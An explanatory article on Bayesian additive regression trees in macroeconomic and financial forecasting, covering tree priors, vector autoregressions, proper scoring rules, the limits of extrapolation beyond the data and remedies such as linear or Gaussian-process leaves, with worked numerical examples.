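# Bayesian additive regression trees in economic and financial forecasting

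## Background: regression trees, vector autoregressions and forecast scores

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) is a statistical method for predicting an outcome from a set of predictors when the form of their relationship is unknown. It adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and uses a prior distribution to keep each tree's contribution small. A prior distribution describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. Chipman, George and McCulloch (2010) set out the method as a general statistical tool in *BART*. Economists have since built it into models that forecast growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates.

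The forecaster's problem fits in one line:

$$Y = f(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, say next quarter's growth in gross domestic product (GDP), and $x$ contains the predictors the forecaster can observe today. The function $f$ is unknown. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise, which in the basic model is normal with mean zero and constant variance. The usual shortcut is to assume that $f$ is linear. Each predictor then has one coefficient, so a one-point rise in the predictor moves the forecast by the same amount whatever else is happening in the economy.

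A linear model may describe the data well enough in calm periods but may not in a crisis. *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (Huber, Koop and colleagues, 2020) points out that linear methods fit average patterns in past data. During the 2020 pandemic, many series took values far outside their past range, and extending an average pattern to such values along a straight line is risky.

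### A single regression tree

A regression tree replaces the straight line with a short list of yes-or-no questions. Take an invented example with two indicators: the growth of industrial production over the last quarter ($IP$, in percent) and an index of business sentiment ($S$, with 100 as its normal level). The first question is whether industrial production fell by more than 1 percent. If it did, the tree predicts GDP growth of −0.8 percent. If it did not, a second question follows, whether sentiment stands at 100 or above. The prediction is 0.7 percent if so and 0.2 percent otherwise. The three end points are the leaves of the tree, and each holds one number. With $1\{\cdot\}$ equal to one when the condition in braces holds and zero when it does not, the whole tree is

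$$g(x) = -0.8\cdot 1\{IP < -1\} + 0.2\cdot 1\{IP \ge -1,\ S < 100\} + 0.7\cdot 1\{IP \ge -1,\ S \ge 100\}$$

This is a step function. With sentiment at 105, the prediction drops from 0.7 to −0.8 when production growth falls from −0.9 to −1.1 percent, but does not change when growth falls further to −10 percent. The tree also contains an interaction, because sentiment matters only when production is not falling sharply. Tan and Roy (2019), in *Bayesian additive regression trees and the General BART model*, use the same notation to explain why the method handles interactions among several predictors without the researcher specifying them.

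In practice the number of leaves, the predictors in the questions, the thresholds and the leaf values are all unknown. As an illustration, Huber and colleagues estimated a single tree for German GDP growth from six variables, four of which appeared in the tree. On data through 2019, one leaf held the 19 months in which the previous month's estimated GDP growth was at least −1.392 and its growth in industrial production at least 1.774; the fitted value there was 1.594. When they added the first half of 2020, a new question appeared at the top of the tree, asking whether industrial production growth had been below −16.960. Only the six pandemic months met this condition, and the rest of the tree did not change. In a linear regression, those six months could have shifted every coefficient. However, the tree's new branch rests on six observations from one episode, and for any later collapse a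 single tree can predict only the few values in its leaves.

More generally, single trees tend to overfit, fitting noise in the sample, and they are sensitive to the particular data used to fit them, as *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees using Bayesian Model Averaging* (2015) notes. A prior is one way to constrain them.

### Prior, posterior and predictive distribution

Bayesian statistics describes every unknown by a probability distribution. The prior distribution describes the unknowns before the data are observed. The posterior distribution describes them given the data and, by Bayes' theorem, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data for given values of the unknowns.

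A normal prior centered on zero pulls a leaf's value toward zero more strongly when the leaf contains fewer observations. Suppose that three quarters fall into a leaf, that growth in those quarters averaged −2 percent, and that the noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point. Without a prior, the leaf value would be the plain average, −2. A prior with a standard deviation of one weighs as much as one extra observation at zero, so the posterior mean is −1.5 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.5. With thirty quarters and the same average, the posterior mean would be −1.94.

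A forecaster wants the next outcome, however, and not the leaf value. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, define the predictive distribution as an average over the posterior:

$$p(y_{T+1}\mid \text{data}) = \int p(y_{T+1}\mid \theta, \text{data})\; p(\theta\mid \text{data})\, d\theta$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the model's unknowns. The integral rarely has an exact solution, so a computer draws many values of $\theta$ from the posterior and simulates one future outcome for each. These simulated outcomes form the forecast. For the leaf with three quarters, they would have a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, which combines the remaining uncertainty about the leaf value (standard deviation 0.5) with the noise in a single quarter (standard deviation 1).

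Some uses of a forecast require the full distribution rather than a single number. *Beyond Point Forecasts*, a survey of probabilistic forecasting by Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), notes, for example, that financial risk management depends more on the tails of the distribution than on the expected outcome.

### Vector autoregressions and stochastic volatility

Macroeconomic series move together, and forecasters usually want several at once. The standard tool is the vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each series from its own past values and those of the others. An invented example with quarterly growth $g$ and a short-term interest rate $r$, both in percent, has two equations:

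$$g_t = 0.6 + 0.3\,g_{t-1} - 0.1\,r_{t-1} + \varepsilon_{1t}$$

$$r_t = 0.1 + 0.2\,g_{t-1} + 0.9\,r_{t-1} + \varepsilon_{2t}$$

If growth is now 1 and the interest rate is 4, the forecasts for the next quarter are 0.5 and 3.9. Feeding these back into the equations gives 0.36 and 3.71 for the quarter after. The model is rigid because the growth equation applies the same coefficient of 0.3 in a lockdown as in a mild slowdown, so if growth is now −10 instead of 1, the growth forecast for the next quarter falls from 0.5 to −2.8.

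Real VARs are much larger. *Tail Forecasting with Multivariate Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (Clark, Huber and colleagues, 2023) uses 23 quarterly US series and five lags of each. A linear VAR of that size has 115 lag coefficients in each equation and 2,645 in total, with fewer than 200 quarters of data to estimate them. Most forecasting VARs are therefore Bayesian, with a prior that limits overfitting by pulling the coefficients towards simple values.

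Huber and colleagues describe two early responses to the problems the pandemic caused for these models. Schorfheide and Song obtained better forecasts for the first half of 2020 when they estimated their VAR on data through 2019 only. Lenza and Primiceri treated the pandemic months as shocks with a very large variance, which sharply reduces their weight in estimation. They warned that dropping those months may be acceptable for estimating coefficients but greatly understates the uncertainty of later forecasts. Both approaches keep the linear equations and either exclude or downweight the pandemic observations. Huber and Rossini (2020), in *Inference in Bayesian Additive Vector Autoregressive Tree Models*, replace the linear equations with sums of trees, a model they call BAVART.

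The size of the shocks needs a model too. A constant variance implies that the economy is as hard to predict in a financial crisis as in a quiet expansion. Stochastic volatility drops that assumption and lets the variance drift. In Huber and Rossini's version the shock to a series has variance $e^{h_t}$, and its logarithm follows

$$h_t = c + \rho\,(h_{t-1} - c) + \sigma_h \nu_t, \qquad \nu_t \sim N(0,1)$$

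The constant $c$ is the long-run level, $\rho$ determines how slowly the variance returns to it, and $\sigma_h$ sets the size of the surprises. A rise in $h_t$ of about 1.39 doubles the standard deviation of the shock. Martin and colleagues report that VARs with stochastic volatility forecast more accurately than VARs without it, especially on measures that use the entire predictive distribution. But $\rho$ is usually close to one, and Clark and colleagues caution that the forecast variance then adjusts slowly, which is a drawback when conditions change within weeks.

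### How economists test forecasts

A flexible model can fit almost any past data, so a close fit is weak evidence that it will forecast well. A better test is to forecast each period using only data from earlier periods. Huber and Rossini first estimated their models of US bond yields on data from June 1961 to June 2006 and forecast July 2006. They then repeatedly added a month to the estimation sample and forecast again until the end of 2019, which gave them 160 predictive distributions to compare with outcomes. Other researchers use a sample of fixed length instead of an expanding one, dropping old observations as new ones arrive so that the estimates can follow a changing economy.

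Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP and revise it later, sometimes by a lot. A test on today's revised figures therefore gives the model information that no forecaster had at the time. A real-time test avoids this by using the data as they stood on each forecast date. Clark and colleagues run a real-time test, with forecasts from 1997 to 2020 at horizons of 1, 4, 8 and 12 quarters. The horizon is the number of quarters from the last observation to the quarter being forecast. To forecast more than one quarter ahead, most of their models work iteratively, simulating the next quarter, treating the result as data and then simulating the quarter after that.

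Researchers generally report a model's score as a ratio to the score of a benchmark model. When lower scores are better, a ratio of 0.93 means a 7 percent improvement. These ratios depend heavily on the benchmark. In the tests by Clark and colleagues, a linear VAR with constant variance scored about 10 percent worse at four quarters than their benchmark, the same VAR with stochastic volatility. A new model could therefore beat the constant-variance VAR by 8 percent and still do worse than the one with stochastic volatility. Many studies add a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference between two models' scores is larger than chance would explain.

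The choice of period can matter as much. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) compares linear methods for forecasting US inflation. Broken adaptive ridge was the most accurate one month ahead over 1990–2019, less accurate than its rivals at most horizons in 2020–2021, and about as accurate as them in 2022–2025.

### The scores

The most familiar score, the root mean squared error, evaluates only point forecasts. It is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Squaring gives large misses great weight. A model that errs by half a point in 39 quarters and by ten points in one has a root mean squared error of 1.66, against 0.5 without the bad quarter, so a single pandemic observation can determine which model scores better. Some studies, including Huber and Rossini's, report the mean squared error instead. A ratio of 0.91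 in mean squared error corresponds to about 0.95 in root mean squared error, so the same improvement looks almost twice as large in mean squared error.

Scores for whole distributions must also be proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a score proper if forecasters can expect no better result than the one they get by stating their true beliefs. An improper score would reward exaggerated confidence or caution.

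The log predictive score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual value. Higher is better, although some authors reverse the sign. Suppose two models both forecast growth with a normal distribution and a mean of 0.5 percent, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other with 2, and growth turns out to be −2 percent. The narrow forecast scores −12.7 and the wide one −2.4, so one such quarter can outweigh the gains from years of slightly sharper forecasts.

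The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is milder. For a forecast with cumulative distribution function $F$ and an outcome $y$ it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \left(F(z) - 1\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz = E|\hat y - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|\hat y - \hat y'|$$

where $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second offsets the part of that distance that comes from the spread of the forecast itself. Lower is better, the units are those of the series, and for a forecast without any spread the CRPS equals the absolute error. In the example above the narrow forecast has a CRPS of 2.22 and the wide one 1.57. The order is the same as under the log score, but the gap is far less dramatic.

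The energy score extends the CRPS to several variables jointly by replacing the absolute difference in the formula with the distance between two points. Clark and colleagues apply it to growth, inflation and unemployment together. Because the score measures distance in the units of the data, a volatile series tends to count for more than a stable one unless the researcher rescales them.

The quantile score concerns one point of the distribution. Let $Q$ be the forecast of the value that the outcome should fall below with probability $\tau$. The score is

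$$\mathrm{QS} = (y - Q)\,(\tau - 1\{y \le Q\})$$

and lower is again better. Take $\tau = 0.10$ and a model that puts this quantile of growth at −1 percent. If growth comes in at 2, the score is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. If growth comes in at −3, the score is (−2) × (−0.9) = 1.8. A gloomier model with its quantile at −2.5 would score 0.45 in both cases. It loses 0.15 in the good quarter and gains 1.35 in the bad one, so the two models tie if exactly one quarter in ten is bad. If bad quarters are more frequent than that, the gloomier model wins.

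Averaging the quantile score over all quantiles and doubling it gives the CRPS. Clark and colleagues also use versions that put more weight on the low or the high quantiles, to focus on one tail. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. A model may therefore have the best CRPS but score worse than other models in the left tail.

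### From single trees to BART

Researchers used trees to analyse survey data as early as 1963, and the classification and regression tree (CART) method of Breiman and coauthors made them popular from 1984. *A Bayesian approach to CART* (Chipman, George and McCulloch, 1997) proposed priors that favour trees with few nodes, and *Bayesian CART model search* (1998) combined a prior on trees with a random search for promising ones. Other methods combined many trees. Boosting fits trees in sequence, each to what the earlier ones leave unexplained. Random forests, which Breiman introduced in 2001, average many randomised trees. BART brought together Bayesian priors on trees and the use of many trees. It first appeared in a technical report in June 2006. A conference paper from the same year, *Bayesian Ensemble Learning* (Chipman, George and McCulloch, 2006), presented it as related to boosting but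 with a prior and a likelihood. The full article was published in 2010.

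## How a sum of trees approximates an unknown function

BART replaces the unknown function $f$ with a sum of $m$ regression trees. Chipman and colleagues write the model as

$$Y = g(x; T_1, M_1) + g(x; T_2, M_2) + \dots + g(x; T_m, M_m) + \varepsilon$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ is normal, as before. $T_j$ is the structure of tree $j$ (its questions and thresholds), and $M_j$ is the set of its leaf values. An observation $x$ lands in one leaf of each tree, and the prediction is the sum of those $m$ leaf values. Tan and Roy note that readers often expect an average instead. With the usual 200 or 250 trees, each leaf value is a small part of the prediction, and a prior keeps it small.

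### Main effects and interactions

Take two invented trees for quarterly GDP growth, in percent. The first uses only the growth of industrial production ($IP$). The second uses the sentiment index ($S$) and the term spread ($D$), which is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates:

$$g_1 = -0.5\cdot 1\{IP < -1\} + 0.3\cdot 1\{IP \ge -1\}$$

$$g_2 = -0.4\cdot 1\{S < 100,\ D < 0\} + 0.1\cdot 1\{S < 100,\ D \ge 0\} + 0.2\cdot 1\{S \ge 100\}$$

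Their five leaf values combine into six predictions:

| | $S < 100$, $D < 0$ | $S < 100$, $D \ge 0$ | $S \ge 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $IP < -1$ | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| $IP \ge -1$ | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Moving from the top row to the bottom row adds 0.8 in every column. The tree that contains production uses no other variable, so production has a main effect, one that does not depend on the other predictors. A rise in the spread from below zero to above it adds 0.5 when sentiment is weak and nothing when sentiment is strong, so the second tree contains an interaction. A tree that splits on three variables can contain a three-way interaction. If every tree split on just one variable, the model would be a sum of step functions, one for each predictor.

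A linear regression can also include interactions, but the researcher has to choose them in advance. The 115 lagged predictors in the VAR of Clark and colleagues form 6,555 pairs. In BART, an interaction can enter whenever a tree splits on a second variable.

### The approximation in numbers

Suppose the true relation is $f(x) = x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. Nine trees with one split each, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, can approximate this line. Each tree contributes −0.05 below its threshold and +0.05 above it, and a tree without a split adds a constant of 0.5. At $x = 0.37$, three trees contribute +0.05 and six contribute −0.05, so the sum is 0.35. Over the whole interval the sum is a staircase of ten steps, at heights 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and never lies more than 0.05 from the line. Nineteen trees would halve the largest error.

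The same nine pairs of leaf values can also approximate the curve $x^2$ if the thresholds move to $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$, $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ and so on up to $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$. The thresholds are closer together where the curve is steeper, and the largest error is again 0.05.

With one predictor, the sum has no advantage over a single tree with ten leaves, which produces the same staircase. With two predictors, it does. For $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, nine one-split trees per predictor, 18 in total, stay within 0.1 of $f$. A single tree divides the unit square into rectangles and assigns one value to each. On a rectangle with sides $a$ and $b$, $x_1 + x_2$ varies by up to $a + b$, so an error of at most 0.1 requires $a + b \le 0.2$. Each rectangle then has an area of at most 0.01, so the tree needs at least 100 leaves. With ten predictors, steps of the same width require 90 one-split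 trees or a single tree with ten billion leaves.

A large tree also has little data in each leaf. If 200 quarters are spread evenly over 100 leaves, each leaf has two, whereas a one-split tree with its threshold in the middle has 100 on each side. In *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) proved a general version of this for outcomes that are sums of smooth functions of $s$ separate predictors. If a tree predicts with the average outcome in each leaf, its expected squared error cannot shrink faster than $n^{-2/(s+2)}$ with $n$ observations, even if someone who knows the true function chooses the splits. Methods designed for additive functions can reach a rate of $n^{-2/3}$ for any fixed $s$. With ten predictors, halving the error takes at least 64 times as much data at the first rate and 2.8 times as much at the second. The tree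 needs more data because each leaf average ignores the data in all the other leaves.

Sums of trees can avoid this limit. According to *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (2022), their error can shrink at a rate that depends on the number of predictors in the largest interaction, not the total number of predictors. The result assumes that the trees already have the right structure and the predictors in different components are independent. Macroeconomic series are far from independent, and neither theorem is about BART itself. The theory makes it plausible that a sum of small trees will need less data than one big tree when most effects are additive, but only forecast tests can show whether BART achieves this on a particular series.

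### Many sets of trees, one function

Different sets of trees can produce exactly the same function. In the GDP example, adding 0.2 to both leaves of the first tree and subtracting 0.2 from all three leaves of the second does not change any prediction. Two trees could also split the production effect, or one could overstate it and another offset the excess. Chipman and colleagues call the trees an "overcomplete basis" for this reason. The prior makes some of these sets more probable than others but does not single one out.

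This redundancy does not harm the forecast, which depends only on the sum of the trees. Clark and colleagues add that it even helps the sampling algorithm, which can shift part of the fit from one tree to another. But it also means that no single tree can be given an economic interpretation. For example, a leaf value of −0.5 for quarters of falling production does not estimate the effect of falling production on growth, because other trees may assign positive values to the same quarters.

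A predictor's effect therefore has to be measured from the whole sum of trees. Chipman and colleagues do this with partial dependence. They set one predictor to a chosen value in every observation, leave the others unchanged, average the predictions, and repeat this for other values. In the GDP example, this gives a production effect of 0.8 for either version of the trees. Counting how often the trees split on each variable is less reliable because, as Chipman and colleagues found, irrelevant predictors get mixed in with the relevant ones when there are many trees.

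### Other ways of combining trees

A random forest also uses hundreds of trees, but each tree predicts the entire outcome, so the forest averages their predictions. If a forest of 200 trees forecasts growth of 2 percent, the individual trees' forecasts scatter around 2 percent. In a BART model with 200 trees and the same forecast, each tree contributes 0.01 percentage points on average.

Boosting is closer to BART because it also adds up small trees. But standard boosting builds each tree only once and weakens it by multiplying it by a small constant. BART fixes the number of trees at the start and revisits every tree many times. It uses a prior to weaken the trees, and it produces a posterior distribution rather than a single fitted function.

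Like BART, Bayesian averaging of single-tree models starts from a prior on trees and predicts with a weighted sum of many trees, in its case using posterior probabilities as weights. But each tree in that average fits the whole function, so each has the 100-leaf problem for $x_1 + x_2$. In BART, a single posterior draw consists of $m$ trees that add up to one function, and the draws are averaged afterward.

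### In what sense BART is nonparametric

Economists usually call BART nonparametric, a word with several meanings. Clark and colleagues consider three of them and conclude that the term applies to BART.

Under the loosest definition, a nonparametric method makes as few assumptions as possible. BART's treatment of $f$ fits this definition because the researcher does not specify the shape of any effect or the interactions. However, BART assumes that the noise is normally distributed, which is as parametric an assumption as it is in linear regression.

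A stricter definition of a nonparametric model requires the number of parameters to adapt to the data. The number of trees is normally fixed, but the number of leaves is not. When Chipman and colleagues fitted a single tree to a simulated data set, trees with 17 leaves had considerable posterior probability, even though the prior puts most of its weight on trees with two or three leaves.

The third definition requires an infinite-dimensional parameter space. Clark and colleagues point to the prior on trees, which amounts to a prior over an infinite-dimensional space of functions. They concede that conditioning on data makes the model finite-dimensional, as it does for other methods called nonparametric.

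BART still makes assumptions about $f$, even though it passes these tests. It can only produce step functions, which matters most at the edge of the data.

### Beyond the edge of the data

The staircase for $f(x) = x$ has its last step at 0.95, so the prediction is 0.95 at both $x = 1.5$ and $x = 10$. It stays constant because of how the algorithm draws the thresholds. *Minnesota BART* (Lima, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) and *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (Pfarrhofer and Stelzer, 2025) use macroeconomic models in which the algorithm draws each threshold from the predictor's observed range. The outermost leaves therefore extend to infinity, and no tree can change its prediction outside that range.

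BART forecasts a trending series poorly once the series moves beyond the range of the sample. Suppose a GDP index rises by 0.5 points a quarter and ends the sample at 150, and a BART model predicts next quarter's index from the current one. All later quarters fall into the same outermost leaves, so the forecast stays near 150 while the index climbs to 154 within two years.

Trees have the same difficulty with unprecedented values. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (2021) warns that random forests and boosted trees cannot predict values outside the range of past outcomes, an important limitation for series such as hours worked during the pandemic. This is strictly true of random forests, which average past outcomes, but a sum of trees can go a little beyond that range. If falling production and an inverted term spread had never coincided in the sample, the forecast of −0.9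 in the table could lie below every growth rate on record. However deep the slump, though, the forecast cannot fall below the sum of each tree's lowest leaf value.

Huber and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that regression trees are ideally suited to extreme observations because they can model outliers. The two positions apply at different times. A tree can give the first pandemic months their own leaf, as the tree for German GDP did, but only once those months are in the sample.

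The forecast intervals also do not widen enough outside the range of the training data. Chipman and colleagues report that BART's intervals widen at points far from the data, which is reasonable for gaps within the observed range, where different posterior draws place their thresholds differently. Wang, He and Hahn (2022), in *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference*, show that this fails outside the range. They trained XBART, a faster relative of BART, on 200 simulated observations of ten predictors and drew the test points from a wider distribution. For a linear true function, the root mean squared error rose from 1.99 inside the training range to 3.53 outside it, but the average length of the 90 percent intervals rose only from 5.57 to 5.68. The intervals contained 84 percent of the outcomes inside the range and 58 percent outside.

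With many predictors, new points fall outside the range of past data fairly often. If 23 series were stable and independent, about one new quarter in five would have at least one series outside its range over the previous 200 quarters. The margin would usually be small, so a flat prediction would add little error, but the error can be large when a series trends or during a crisis.

### Remedies and their costs

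The standard precaution is to transform the data first. Lima and colleagues convert their 22 quarterly US series to stationary form, usually growth rates, so that their typical values do not drift over time. In the example above, a rise of 0.5 points is well within the range of past changes, and adding the forecast change to the latest index value continues the trend. However, the model then omits the level unless the researcher adds it back as a predictor. Differencing also doesn't help when the growth rate itself moves outside its past range.

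A second option is to add a linear function to the sum of trees. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) includes a BART model of this kind among the models it compares. It predicts each series with a linear function of the series' own past values plus 250 trees that use all the other series. The linear part can continue a movement in the series itself, but the effects of the other series remain flat beyond their past range. Clark and colleagues' mixBART includes all the lags in its linear function. In both models, the linear part extrapolates a slope estimated mostly from normal times, which is the weakness of linear models that led economists to use trees.

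Each leaf can also have its own linear equation in the variables on which its tree splits, as in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees with Model Trees* (Prado, Moral and Parnell, 2021). Such a tree reproduces $f(x) = x$ exactly with a single split and continues the line beyond the data. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* notes that a random forest with linear leaves likewise extrapolates as a linear model does.

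Prado and colleagues tested their version on a standard simulated function with a sine-shaped interaction, a squared term and two linear terms. Ten trees with linear leaves had a lower median error than 200 ordinary trees in all nine combinations of sample size and number of predictors. In the largest case, the ten trees used about 78 parameters per posterior draw, compared with 474 for the ordinary trees. The test points came from the same range as the training data, so the results are evidence of a better fit within that range but don't test extrapolation. The method also had the lowest or second-lowest median error on three of four real data sets. The exception was the data set on ozone levels in Los Angeles.

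Linear leaves also have drawbacks. A tree with five leaves and two splitting variables has 15 parameters instead of five. The researcher must put the predictors on a common scale, which ordinary BART does not require, and choosing the relevant variables becomes harder. A slope estimated from only a few quarters in an outer leaf can also cause a large forecast error.

Gaussian processes are a more cautious choice. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions in which values at nearby points are strongly correlated and the correlation fades with distance. *GP-BART* (2022) places one in every leaf as part of the model. Wang and colleagues keep the fitted trees unchanged and use the Gaussian process only for prediction. If a new point lies outside the range of the training data in its leaf of a tree, they draw that tree's contribution from a Gaussian process fitted to the leaf's training data.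 Otherwise, they use the leaf's constant as usual. The table gives their results for points outside the training range, with intervals that should contain 90 percent of outcomes.

| True function | Error, constant leaves | Error, with Gaussian process | Coverage, constant leaves | Coverage, with Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.53 | 2.51 | 58% | 82% |
| Curved function of the distance from a fixed point | 13.06 | 10.63 | 30% | 47% |
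| Sine, square and product terms | 9.81 | 8.55 | 62% | 71% |
| Largest of three predictors | 1.49 | 1.25 | 77% | 87% |

Both error and coverage improve in every row, but coverage never reaches 90 percent and stays below 50 percent in the second row. Wang and colleagues write that extrapolation "always requires a leap of faith". By design, the method can continue a trend only for a short distance, because far from the data the correlation disappears and the prediction returns to the leaf's constant. With the settings they chose, the variance that the Gaussian processes add across all trees also cannot exceed the sample variance of the outcome, which may be too little for a shock many times larger than anything in the sample.

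Gaussian-process leaves also take longer to compute. Yee, Ghosh and Deshpande (2024), in *Scalable piecewise smoothing with BART*, point out that updating a tree with constant leaves takes time proportional to the number of observations, while the time for Gaussian-process leaves grows with the cube of the number in each leaf. Ten times as many observations in a leaf therefore take about a thousand times as long, and the algorithm repeats the update for every tree in every iteration. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by adding the Gaussian processes after fitting and using at most 100 training points per leaf. Yee and colleagues instead use small neural networks in the leaves, so the time again grows linearly with the number of observations, but they aim to remove the jumps between steps rather than to extrapolate.

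## The priors that keep each tree weak, and whether they work

Without restrictions, 200 trees could fit the noise in 200 quarters of data almost perfectly. Chipman and colleagues therefore put a prior on the depth of each tree, another on its leaf values and a third on the variance of the noise. All trees share the same priors and are independent of one another before the model is fitted to the data. The researcher also has to choose the number of trees.

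### Depth

The depth prior describes a tree that grows downward from a single node, the root, at depth 0. When a node splits, its two children lie one level deeper. A node at depth $d$ splits with probability

$$p_d = 0.95\,(1+d)^{-2}$$

which is 0.95 at the root, 0.2375 at depth 1 and about 0.106 at depth 2. A tree has one leaf if the root does not split, which happens with probability 0.05. It has two leaves if the root splits and neither child does. For three leaves, the root and one of its children must split, and the other child and the two grandchildren must not:

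$$P(2\text{ leaves}) = 0.95 \times 0.7625^2 \approx 0.55$$

$$P(3\text{ leaves}) = 0.95 \times 2 \times 0.2375 \times 0.7625 \times 0.894^2 \approx 0.28$$

Trees with four leaves have probability 0.09 and larger ones 0.03. The mean is about 2.5 leaves.

When a node splits, every predictor is equally likely to be chosen, although other priors can favor a few of them. Every observed value of the chosen predictor is then equally likely to become the threshold. Under the prior, 60 percent of trees have only one or two leaves, too few to contain an interaction. In a model with 200 trees, about 80 would therefore be large enough to contain one, usually between just two predictors.

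The prior allows large trees, and trees grow larger with more data. Chipman and colleagues fitted 50 trees to simulated data and found an average of 2.52 leaves per tree with 100 observations, almost the same as the prior mean of 2.51, and 3.34 with 10,000. This suggests that in a sample of 100 or 200 quarters the prior largely determines the size of the trees, while the data mainly affect which predictors and thresholds appear in them.

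### Leaf values

Each leaf value has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_\mu$. To choose $\sigma_\mu$, Chipman and colleagues first shift and rescale the outcome so that its lowest observed value is −0.5 and its highest is 0.5. The prediction is a sum of $m$ independent leaf values, so its prior standard deviation is $\sqrt{m}\,\sigma_\mu$. They set $k$ of these standard deviations equal to half the range:

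$$k\sqrt{m}\,\sigma_\mu = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma_\mu = \frac{0.5}{k\sqrt{m}}$$

With the default $k = 2$, the prior gives a 95 percent probability that the unknown function lies within the observed range of the outcome. With 200 trees, $\sigma_\mu$ is about 0.018. If quarterly growth has ranged from −4 to 6 percent, a range of 10 percentage points, one leaf typically moves the forecast by 0.18 points. Positive and negative leaf values partly cancel, so the sum of 200 has a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

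This prior shrinks leaf values strongly toward zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the prior on a leaf weighs as much as 32 extra observations at zero. The estimate for a leaf with three quarterly observations then moves only 9 percent of the way from zero to the average of what the other trees leave unexplained, while the estimate for a leaf with 100 moves 76 percent.

Adding one quarter in which growth was −34 percent widens the range to 40 points and raises a typical leaf value from 0.18 to 0.71 points. With the same noise, the prior on a leaf now weighs as much as two observations instead of 32, and the leaf with three quarters moves 60 percent of the way to their average. This single observation has loosened the prior for every other quarter in the sample and moved its center, the midpoint of the observed range, from 1 percent to −14 percent. Plentiful data will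 override a misplaced center, but Chipman and colleagues note that predictions shrink towards it where information is scarce. The researcher would have to raise $k$ from 2 to 8 to restore a typical leaf value of 0.18 points, which is far outside the range of 1 to 3 that Chipman and colleagues found to work well. It would be simpler to leave the extreme quarter out when calculating the range.

The default can also be unsuitable when there are no outliers. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, McCartan and Huang (2026) compared BART with simplified versions that keep the trees from one iteration of the fitting algorithm and re-estimate only the leaf values. On several data sets, a simplified version predicted better than full BART. McCartan and Huang suspect this happened because the leaf variance was poorly chosen and there were few observations per predictor. The results became more uniform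 when they tuned the variance by cross-validation. Macroeconomic models also have few observations per predictor. The VAR of Clark and colleagues has fewer than two quarters of data for each lagged predictor in an equation.

An alternative is to give the leaf variance its own prior and estimate it. Wenkel, Smith and Klein (2026) did this in *Bayesian Additive Regression Tree Copula Processes for Scalable Distributional Prediction*, which extends BART to outcomes that are not normally distributed. They found that estimating the variance made their extended model more accurate, but found no similar benefit in standard BART.

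### Noise

The noise variance has a scaled inverse chi-square prior:

$$\sigma^2 \sim \frac{\nu\lambda}{\chi^2_\nu}$$

The degrees of freedom, $\nu$, determine how concentrated the prior is, and $\lambda$ sets its scale. Chipman and colleagues start from a rough estimate of the noise, $\hat\sigma$, the residual standard deviation of an ordinary linear regression on the same predictors. This estimate tends to be too high because the residuals include any nonlinear effects the regression missed. They choose $\lambda$ so that $\sigma$ lies below $\hat\sigma$ with probability $q$. The default is $\nu = 3$ and $q = 0.90$. The medians in the table follow from the chi-square distribution.

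| Setting | $\nu$ | $q$ | Prior median of $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 0.75 | 0.85 $\hat\sigma$ |
| Default | 3 | 0.90 | 0.50 $\hat\sigma$ |
| Aggressive | 3 | 0.99 | 0.22 $\hat\sigma$ |

If a linear regression for growth leaves residuals with a standard deviation of 2 points, the default prior gives a 50% probability to a noise level below 1 point. That is optimistic for a series that no model predicts much better than a linear one. But with three degrees of freedom, the prior carries only about as much weight as three observations, so 200 quarters of data can easily outweigh it. Chipman and colleagues advise against using fewer than three degrees of freedom, because the prior then favors very small noise levels and the trees overfit.

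When there are more predictors than observations, the linear regression has no unique solution, so $\hat\sigma$ is set to the standard deviation of the outcome instead. This raises the prior noise level, sometimes by a lot.

### The number of trees

Chipman and colleagues recommend 200 trees. In their experience, accuracy improves greatly as the number rises from one, then levels off and eventually declines very slowly, so using too few trees does more harm than using too many. Forecasters could instead put a prior on the number or choose it by cross-validation, but both take much more computing time.

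Because the leaf standard deviation shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, adding trees does not widen the prior on the whole function. McCartan and Huang proved that the prior approaches a Gaussian process as the number of trees goes to infinity, in a version of BART where all nodes at the same level of a tree use the same splitting rule. For ordinary trees too, the prior correlation between the function's values at two points equals the probability that a tree drawn from the prior puts both points in the same leaf.

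Under the default prior, a single predictor usually has little effect on the forecast. A tree has 1.5 splits on average, so if two quarters differ in only one of 115 lagged predictors, the probability that a tree splits on that lag is at most 1.3 percent, and the prior correlation between the two quarters' predictions is at least 0.987. If growth ranges over 10 points, moving this lag from its lowest to its highest observed value changes predicted growth by an amount with a prior standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. The prior thus favors small effects from many predictors, which is sensible if many of them matter a little but a handicap if only a few matter a lot.

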